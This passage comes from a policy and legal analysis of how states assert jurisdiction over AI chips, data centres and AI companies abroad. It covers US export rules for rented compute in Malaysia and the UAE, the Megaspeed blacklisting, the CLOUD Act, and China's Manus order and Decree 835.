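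The November rule sets separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, where the Commerce Department had eased its controls in July 2026. Holland & Knight reports that sending advanced chips there requires a licence unless the transaction involves only certain entities that already have approval. An approved local company can qualify for this exemption, but a company does not qualify just because it is American-owned.

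### Did BIS have the power?

The 2018 Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was none of these, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, and has now issued the rule without it. WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

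BIS can answer that it is regulating the chip and not the service. A chip is plainly an item, and export law has long restricted what people do with items after delivery. If a supplier may not ship a machine tool for use in a missile factory, forbidding it to ship a server for use by a Chinese AI laboratory would not extend the law much.

That reasoning covers new shipments, and it can be stretched to cover a change of customer. It works much less well for a data centre that was already serving a Chinese company in October 2026 and continues to do so. Nobody exports anything and the use of the chips stays the same, so BIS has no obvious event to license. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would exempt the operator from. This may be why BIS threatens these data centres with the loss of future chips.

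BIS also interprets a 2023 rule in a way that would make many of the old rentals unlawful from the start. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says it has always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, and that companies in breach should report themselves.

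The older control depends on the customer's share of the machines in a data centre, while section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power, so they cover different data centres. If a Shanghai company rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre, it has 60 per cent of the machines but uses 4.7 million TPP, well below the new threshold. If it rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger one, it has 10 per cent of the machines but is over the new threshold.

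Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and BIS's own record makes them hard to accept. In May 2025, BIS published a policy on companies that supply chips to cloud providers training models for Chinese customers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS described such supply as a warning sign of possible weapons or military intelligence uses. If the 2023 rule had already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main user, BIS would probably have mentioned it. But "for an entity" is broad wording, and a data centre that a supplier equips for a single Chinese tenant is arguably "for" that tenant.

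A US court might read the statute more narrowly than BIS does. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review rules, so a data centre operator might get a ruling only by showing that BIS had acted wholly beyond its powers, or by defending itself against a penalty. Few companies that need BIS's permission for future shipments will want to do either.

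### Enforcement through suppliers

BIS relies first on the companies that sell the hardware. Nvidia and the server makers have assets, staff and customers in the United States, and a wilful breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. These companies can also refuse a sale on suspicion, without the evidence a court would require. The presumption of knowledge gives them a reason to do so, because a data centre that keeps its customer list secret becomes a legal risk to its supplier.

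Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, illustrates how this works. Founded in 2023 as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg reports cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring pointed to possible diversion of chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

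The US government added Megaspeed to its blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia began refusing to sell to the company. The listing followed news reports of close ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, an accusation that China calls groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not yet acted, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. The US Justice and Commerce departments described their investigation on 16 November but announced no charges against the company.

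Blacklisting cuts off new American hardware and makes spare parts harder to get, but it cannot recover chips that a company already has. BIS also warns that any dealings with a listed company are a red flag. The six related firms on the list include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Washington can thus put pressure on a customer and on others who deal with the data centre.

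The threat of a ban on future purchases deters only companies that expect to buy again. A shell company set up to equip one data centre for one Chinese tenant has little to lose. It can serve the tenant until the chips wear out or fall too far behind newer ones, which may take several years.

### Prosecutions and partners abroad

The United States can also prosecute people within its reach. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments to China.

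Prosecutors could reach Hsu easily because he lived in Texas and ran his business there. They also had goods to seize and false papers to show a court. If a manager in Johor opens an account for a customer from Shanghai, both the manager and the evidence are in Malaysia. The Justice and Commerce departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. This figure counts charges, not convictions, and smuggling cases are a poor guide to how prosecutors would prove an unlawful rental.

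US officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site abroad. In June 2025, BIS agents working with Singaporean law enforcement checked Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. Singapore had opened its own investigation in February into suspected false declarations about servers. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in a panel discussion that Singapore learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

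Singapore asked the United States for help with Megaspeed's declarations and with getting information from Supermicro, the American server maker that Singapore believes took part in the transactions. Teo said that Supermicro had provided very little. Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests. Teo declined to guess why, noting that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. The United States depends on governments like Singapore's for access to buildings and witnesses, and they may become less willing to provide it if they get little help in return.

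### Singapore, Malaysia and China respond

In a joint statement on 17 November, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the rule and seeking "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. They did not object to the United States regulating those companies. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws, including export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

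Singapore promised to act against those who break its own laws. Its investigation of Megaspeed concerns false declarations, which it can punish without enforcing an American rule. Singapore also has its own reasons to stop companies lying to their suppliers, because it depends on its reputation as a trading centre. Renting chips openly to a Chinese company involves no such lie, so Singapore would need another legal basis to stop it.

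Malaysia has gone further. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply and that the government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had explained them. He was more cautious about alleged smuggling and wanted to see the shipping documents before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia would comply with whatever rules the relevant country set.

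Data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption to data centres, with a quarter of construction postponed, would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is a modest loss for a worst case, but lenders were already nervous before the rule appeared. Bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled.

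Malaysia is also changing its own law. In July 2026 it added requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful American AI chips. It has yet to introduce its planned disclosure rules for data centres, and the digital ministry expects to put its data centre bill before parliament in 2027, subject to government approval. The American deadline for existing services falls in February, so operators may have to tell American suppliers who their customers are before Malaysian law requires them to tell their own government. An analyst told The Straits Times that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

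Malaysia could in theory order its operators to keep serving Chinese tenants, as European governments ordered their companies to supply the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. But Malaysia couldn't supply the next generation of chips, so the operators' machines would soon be outdated.

China has protested and threatened countermeasures, and it could go further. It has authority over the Chinese tenants by nationality, so it could forbid them to disclose their owners to foreign data centres. Such an order would probably backfire, because a data centre could not complete its checks, and BIS would presume that the data centre's supplier knew of a prohibited use. The supplier would stop shipping, and the operator would have a strong reason to replace the Chinese tenant with one that discloses its owners.

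## Data centres on one state's soil, run by another state's companies

Washington based its claim to jurisdiction over the Johor rentals on the origin of the chips. Its claim is more conventional where an American company runs the data centre, because a state may regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Many governments promote local data centres to control their own data and AI services, and then hire a foreign company to run the centres.

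A host government can seize a foreign cloud company's servers, wipe them and install other software, but it can't easily take over the service. The operator manages the machines with software and access keys that it may keep in another country, and without the keys the stored data may be unreadable. Seizure may therefore give the government some chips but cut its own ministries off from a service they were using.

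### Who operates the data centres

Richardson and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They used the AI search tool Perplexity to look for data centre projects in 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with a recorded value of $360 billion. The projects include supercomputers, public clouds and sites that are only planned. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

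| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but those projects accounted for almost half of the total value. Richardson and colleagues use value as a stand-in for computing power, which few projects disclose.

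These shares are uncertain because the data don't identify an operator for every project. If American companies ran all the unassigned projects, their share of the value would be 84 per cent. If host-country companies ran them all, the host-country share would be 47 per cent, about the same as the American share. The paper's figure for the share of value operated by foreign companies, about 53 per cent, includes Chinese companies in China, and falls to about 49 per cent without them.

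The paper's broadest estimate is that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76 per cent of the world's computing power. This combines the 54 per cent located in the United States, according to a survey of very large data centres, with 48 per cent of the rest. The estimate is a rough measure of where Washington has a legal argument, which a host government may still resist.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites newer figures from the Center for a New American Security's April 2026 index of national AI projects. About 70 per cent of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

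### A warrant for emails in Dublin

In a case about emails, American courts considered whether the United States could use its authority over a company to obtain data the company stored abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that a US warrant has no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the emails without going to Ireland.

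In 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft, holding that Congress had not meant the 1986 law on stored communications to apply abroad and that the invasion of the customer's privacy would take place where the data was. Ireland told the court that it would consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court ruled, and the Court dismissed the case in April 2018.

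The CLOUD Act requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. It applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. Prosecutors still need a warrant to read a customer's files. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, which also let their police request data directly from American companies.

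If a French AI developer keeps its weights in Microsoft's data centre near Paris, American prosecutors could obtain a copy without a French judge taking part. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never be handed over in this way, though he said it had not happened so far. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the key, but the chips have to be able to read the model while it runs.

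The CLOUD Act gives US authorities access to data, but they would need sanctions or export controls to switch off a service.

### An Indian refinery loses its email

Sanctions can interrupt a cloud service even when neither the host state nor the operator's home state has imposed them. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's accounts, and its staff lost access to their email and to Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging program.

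Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, saying it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. The Indian government had already said it does not recognise unilateral sanctions. On 30 July Nayara's lawyer told the court that Microsoft had restored the service, which ended the case without a ruling. Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU.

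EU sanctions bind companies for business they do in Europe, and Microsoft does a lot of business there, so it had reason to be cautious even if the sanctions did not clearly cover an Indian customer's email. India could push back because Microsoft also has staff, customers and a subsidiary in India, so an Indian court order would have mattered to it. A small country whose market Microsoft could leave without much loss would have had much less influence.

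### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed in advance to American control in exchange for chips. In May 2025 the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building it. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners.

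The UAE made concessions on who may use the campus and who runs it. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that American companies will operate the data centres and that the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments also promised to tighten checks on customers. According to The National (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Washington would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE or elsewhere only if they used operators and cloud providers it had approved.

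Approved Emirati organisations must accept regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments, according to the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). G42 is also testing a system that shows American partners in real time how its US-made chips are being used. The system tracks every workload and checks that no unauthorised person or company has access, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. A US official quoted there calls the system voluntary. BIS would like this kind of information about Johor, where it relies on suppliers to ask questions.

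The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 had already removed its Chinese hardware under pressure from the Biden administration, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company. But The New Arab reported in 2025 that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still active in the UAE.

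In return, the UAE has gained better but conditional access to chips. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that American officials called their commitments "ironclad" at a meeting in March 2026. The State Department described the commitment as continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The official summary of the deal, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, does not specify a number of chips, a duration or a procedure for disputes.

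In July 2026 BIS let Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced chips without a licence. It gave G42 and its subsidiary Core42 the same permission only until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply again unless they have "become U.S. companies", according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

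If an Emirati company became American, US authority over it would have a stronger legal basis, because the United States would no longer have to rely on the origin of the chips. But a majority American stake might not be enough to change the company's nationality. Under the test the European Community used against the US pipeline embargo in 1982, a company registered in Abu Dhabi remains Emirati whoever owns it.

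None of this violates Emirati sovereignty, because a state may consent to foreign inspectors and operators on its territory. The UAE can withdraw that consent. If it did, it would keep the buildings and any chips it seized, but it would lose the operators and probably all future deliveries. The UAE's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in November 2026 that data centres must be secured "as sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to every vendor with remote access (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). On this campus, those vendors include the American companies that the agreement requires.

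The Emirati ambassador said in May 2026 that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. By September, officials were planning to spread most of the campus over several sites because of Iranian attacks, though G42 said work was progressing as planned. A press release carried by IT Business Net on 17 November, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as due in 2026. Using observations up to November 2025, the research group Epoch AI expected 200 megawatts by December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028. It estimated that the first 200 megawatts would provide computing power equivalent to 253,000 H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

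### Data embassies

By contrast, a state that hosts a data embassy promises to keep its officials out, so that another state can store data there under its own control.

Estonia keeps copies of its most important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg in case an invasion or cyberattack destroys the originals. A treaty the two countries signed in 2017 makes Estonia's rooms there inviolable, which means Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and exempts the rooms and equipment from search and seizure. The countries needed a separate treaty because the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations was written for embassies and their archives, and might not have covered a rented server room. Estonia also runs its own systems in the data centre, so no foreign cloud company controls the data.

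Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar on a commercial scale. Its technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, with three kinds of hub:

- **Private hub:** A foreign government has a data centre for its own use, under its own law, with immunities set out in a treaty.
- **Extended hub:** A company runs a data centre under the law of a foreign state that has agreed to this with Saudi Arabia.
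- **Virtual hub:** A provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign state, and Saudi courts help to carry out that state's court orders.

Under the last of these, a German insurer could keep its data near Riyadh under German law. But Saudi Arabia can waive only its own authority. An American warrant could still apply to the data if Amazon ran the hub, and American export rules would still apply to any Nvidia chips it used. Estonia avoids most of the warrant problem by running its own systems.

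The guest still depends on the host for electricity and protection. Luxembourg has a good reason to keep its promise, because it markets itself as a safe place for data and has since signed a similar agreement with Monaco. Saudi Arabia would have a similar reason if its hubs attracted many foreign customers, but its first guest would have to trust it without such a record.

### What a dependent state can do

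Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey asked how a country without a leading AI developer can avoid a repeat of the Anthropic shutdown. They rule out training frontier models because a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. The cost of keeping up also rises every year. They recommend several cheaper measures that cover different risks.

The first is an access guarantee from the supplier's government, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. This would help against a hasty order like the one in June 2026, but not if the developer went bankrupt or withdrew the model, or if the supplier's government decided that breaking its promise was worth the consequences. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves cite GPS as a reason for doubt. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal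 in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A guarantee is probably most useful to a country that could retaliate, such as the Netherlands, which could restrict exports of ASML's lithography machines.

With local inference, a state runs models for its ministries and essential services on domestic chips that it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A foreign cloud provider then can't cut off the state's access, and if the operator does no business in the United States, a CLOUD Act order is unlikely to reach the data. The state still has to import the chips and their replacements, and a foreign developer that licenses a closed model to it can withhold the next version.

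A government that has saved a model's open weights doesn't need the developer's continued permission to use them, because nobody can recall the file. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosting service can close. Governments also need enough chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for its model Kimi K3, and if those were H100s, the servers would draw about 80 kilowatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, which by this rough measure is enough power for about sixty such groups of chips.

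A government that switched to an open model would lose some capability. In July 2026 British and American government testers tested Kimi K3, an open model, on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards turned off, completed 28.5. The gap matters most for cyber defence, where a government may face attackers with better models. Attackers can also download the open model and remove its safeguards. Its developer may also decide not to publish the next version.

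Small states can afford more computing power if they share it regionally. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Sharing reduces each country's costs and its need for foreign cloud companies, but the processors are still imported. Members also depend on the host country, which might serve its own ministries first in a crisis. They could limit that risk with a treaty like Estonia's and a guaranteed share of the computing time.

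For critical services, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, an open model at home, and regular tests of switching between them. They argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked, although the June restrictions lasted only eighteen days and may never recur. Even if they are right, a ministry that uses a model to draft letters can wait eighteen days, so the expense of a fallback is easier to justify for hospitals, power grids and cyber defence.

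## China's reach: the Manus order, the blocking decree and open weights

In April 2026 China ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up in Singapore, even though China calls American control over chips in Malaysia "long-arm jurisdiction". Meta complied, although it has almost no business in China. That month China also issued a decree that lets it punish foreigners for carrying out other states' extraterritorial rules. Neither power does much to control open weights, because anyone can copy them once a Chinese developer has published them.

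### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as online research, programming and making presentations. Xiao Hong, also known as Red Xiao, founded the company behind it in China in 2022. According to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026), the company moved to Singapore after launching the agent in 2025, kept only a core technical team from its Chinese staff and stopped serving customers in China. TikTok and the fashion retailer Shein had also set up in Singapore when they came under pressure from Beijing or Washington, though Fortune (2026) judges that the move worked for neither.

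Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. The Wall Street Journal put the price at more than $2 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). By spring the deal looked finished. Manus's employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Manus's investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, had received their money, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing sends warning on ‘de-Chinaing’ by blocking sale of Singapore-based AI firm*.

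Chinese officials had meanwhile begun looking into it. The commerce ministry announced an assessment on 8 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state economic planner, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

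On 27 April the NDRC announced that the government's security review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. The text in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) is one sentence long and refers to "laws and regulations" without naming any.

### The legal ground

A commentary in the state magazine China Today (2026) traces the review system to the Foreign Investment Law, the National Security Law and security review measures from December 2020. Under those measures, companies may not close a deal under review or start merging their businesses before clearance, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Officials normally tell only the parties what they have decided. A researcher at Tsinghua University told Bloomberg that the Manus decision was the first that officials had announced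 publicly in the system's fifteen years.

China's Foreign Investment Law covers foreign investment inside China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The NDRC has not explained how it overcame this limit. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* reports that the NDRC considered where Manus had developed its technology, where its engineers had gained their experience and how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company, rather than relying on where the company was registered. Later Chinese rules on outbound investment made this approach general.

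That is close to the American argument about chips in Johor, since both governments claim authority over something abroad because of where it came from. The European Community answered the pipeline embargo in 1982 by saying that technology has no nationality, which would count against both claims. China had better grounds for part of its claim. If the intellectual property left a company in Beijing, the transfer began on Chinese territory. China may also regulate its own citizens wherever they live. But these grounds would more naturally support a penalty on the founders or the old Chinese company than an order to an American buyer about a Singaporean company.

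### Why Meta complied

China had little leverage over Meta itself, because it already blocks Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 it had much more leverage over the ride-hailing company Didi, which had its main market in China and left the New York Stock Exchange under Chinese pressure. Meta does sell advertising to Chinese exporters seeking customers abroad, and Beijing could have pressured those advertisers, but there is no public evidence that it did.

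Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told Bloomberg that Beijing's remaining leverage was to control the executives' movements and perhaps force them to resign from Meta. That seems the most likely explanation, because Meta had bought Manus largely to catch up in AI agents, and founders who can't leave China are of limited use to a team in California or Singapore.

The reported exit bans also kept China within the oldest limit on jurisdiction, because no Chinese official had to use force in Singapore. China could hold Xiao and Ji only once they had travelled to Beijing, just as Turkey could arrest Lieutenant Demons of the Lotus only once his ship had reached Constantinople. The State Council, China's cabinet, has since given such bans a clearer legal basis. Its Decree 841 authorises them against Chinese citizens who break export control or technology transfer rules, according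 to a US government advisory of 30 November reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026).

The separation took about four months. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by June Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus, locked Manus staff out of its internal systems and told its own employees not to use Manus for company projects. On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus also said it had to delete data some users had generated since the purchase, to comply with regulators in certain jurisdictions. Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders in charge.

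China could reverse the change of ownership but probably not the transfer of knowledge. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Manus had shared its code with Meta before the order and that Meta had built it into its own services. Meta can delete the code, but its engineers have had months to learn from it. The order is therefore more useful to Beijing as a warning to other founders. Shortly before the order, regulators had told Moonshot AI, StepFun and other leading Chinese developers to refuse American investment unless they had explicit approval.

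### Singapore stands aside

Singapore's government made no public comment on the order for more than two months. On 6 July Chee Hong Tat, its national development minister, said China's intervention had not violated local laws, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He said it was up to the home country's government, not Singapore's, to decide whether a technology company may relocate to Singapore.

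He was probably right on the narrow legal point, since China put pressure on people in Beijing and the two companies carried out the separation themselves. But Singapore had authority over Manus because the company was on its territory, and it could have tried to forbid Manus to carry out the order, as France and Britain did with their own companies in 1982. A state doesn't have to use such authority, and Singapore had good reasons not to. Its economy depends on being a base for companies from both China and the United States. A counter-order would also have done nothing for founders who were already in Beijing, whereas in 1982 the French company, its staff and its compressors were all in France.

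Chee's second remark conceded more than he needed to. By his reasoning, the Chinese government still had a say over Manus after the company had left China. If many host states took that view, it would help turn claims based on origin into accepted law. One minister's answer at a business forum is weak evidence that they do, especially since his government was equally accommodating about the American chip rule four months later.

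### Decree 835

State Council Decree 835, issued in April 2026, is China's main instrument against other states' extraterritorial rules. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026) translates all twenty articles in full.

In Article 4, China claims its own right to govern conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. The decree doesn't define the phrase. If another state claims authority over the same conduct, the article refers the dispute to treaty procedures, diplomacy or talks between officials, and no court has a role.

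Under Article 6, the Ministry of Justice and other departments decide whether a foreign measure is improper by considering whether it violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies, and any "other relevant factors". Lawyers anywhere would consider the first two criteria. The third makes it easy to find against almost any sanction on a Chinese company, and the fourth leaves the ministry free to decide as it likes. A Singaporean official who applied the second criterion to the Manus order might well have found China's connection with the conduct too weak.

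Once the ministry announces a finding, nobody may carry out the foreign measure or help others do so. Chinese citizens and organisations that have no choice but to comply with it can apply for an exemption, but the article doesn't provide for foreigners to apply.

Under Article 8 the government can put foreign companies and individuals that promote or take part in an improper measure on a "malicious entity list". It can then refuse them visas, freeze their property in China, fine them, and stop Chinese companies from trading with them or sending them data. It can extend these penalties to companies that a listed company controls or helped to set up. The law firm Jones Day, writing on Mondaq (2026), contrasts this with the US Treasury's sanctions, which automatically cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned persons. China decides case by case who actually controls a company, so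 a company can't tell from a share register whether the penalties will cover it.

Article 13 lets the Ministry of Justice issue prohibition orders, which Jones Day also calls non-enforcement orders. Jones Day expects them to bind everyone in China, but CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) interprets them as addressed to specific people or companies. Anyone who violates an order risks losing government contracts, the right to trade with China and permission to move data across the border, and serious violations can be crimes.

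Article 14 of the decree lets a Chinese company sue in a Chinese court for an injunction and damages if it loses business because someone obeyed an improper foreign measure. Jones Day notes that the decree leaves open whether a Chinese court can hear a case against a foreign company with no assets in China.

### What China has used so far

The commerce ministry issued the first order on 2 May 2026 under an older instrument, the Blocking Rules it adopted in 2021. Global Times' *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order* reports that the ministry prohibited compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese petrochemical companies. The United States had frozen the companies' assets and banned dealings with them, alleging that they had bought Iranian oil. The penalties for disobeying the order are fairly mild. CMS lists warnings, orders to correct the conduct, and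 fines.

The Ministry of Justice has made two findings under Decree 835, both about EU investigations. On 15 May it objected to an investigation into subsidies received by Nuctech, a security equipment company, and on 19 August to a similar one into the online retailer JD.com. According to CMS, the second finding was narrow. China did not dispute that the EU could investigate JD.com, but objected to demands for what it considered excessive information about business inside China. It didn't specify which demands it meant, so a Chinese bank or supplier that receives an EU questionnaire has to guess whether the objection covers it. CMS knew of no prohibition order or listing under the decree at that point, and the American advisory at the end of November still cited only these two uses.

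China has used neither instrument over AI chips. When Washington published its rule on rented chips in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks, The Straits Times reported. The foreign ministry's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" describes what Decree 835 is meant to counter, but the ministry used it at a press conference, not in a finding under Article 6. Beijing may have held back partly because Xi Jinping was about to host President Trump. A blocking order would also have put pressure on the data centres that Chinese companies still want to rent from.

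American officials describe Decree 835 and five other recent decrees as a serious new risk for companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the decrees were "defensive in nature", targeted no particular country and drew on other countries' laws, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The reply has some merit, since Britain and the EU had blocking laws decades earlier. But the EU's law mainly protects European companies from foreign rules, and Geopolitechs points out that China has added a list for punishing foreigners and its own claim to jurisdiction abroad.

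The ministry also called the American advisory "malicious interference" in China's internal affairs. Under the Nicaragua judgment, intervention requires coercion, and it is hard to see how advice to American companies could coerce China.

### A Malaysian operator between two laws

Suppose a Malaysian company has rented 400 Nvidia B200 chips in Johor to a customer from Shanghai since early 2026. The chips together exceed the US threshold of 12 million TPP, so the company applies for a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses, and the company cancels the contract in February 2027 to protect its supply of chips.

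China has not so far forbidden the cancellation, because the Ministry of Justice has made no finding about the chip rule. The customer might still sue under Article 14, which doesn't expressly require such a finding. If the customer won, it could collect from the operator's assets in China. If the operator had none there, the customer would have to ask a Malaysian court to enforce the judgment.

Beijing would also have to choose which legal instrument to use. Article 19 of Decree 835 gives precedence to other Chinese rules on foreign measures that restrict normal trade between Chinese companies and third countries. That description fits what happened in Johor well, which suggests that the 2021 Blocking Rules, with their milder penalties, would apply. But the Ministry of Justice has so much discretion that an operator could not rely on this.

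How much either government can hurt the operator depends on its business:

| Operator in Johor | What Washington can do | What Beijing could do |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian, with no business in China | Stop new chips, blacklist the company | Refuse visas, bar Chinese customers |
| Malaysian, with Chinese suppliers or a Chinese subsidiary | The same | Also freeze assets and cut off equipment |
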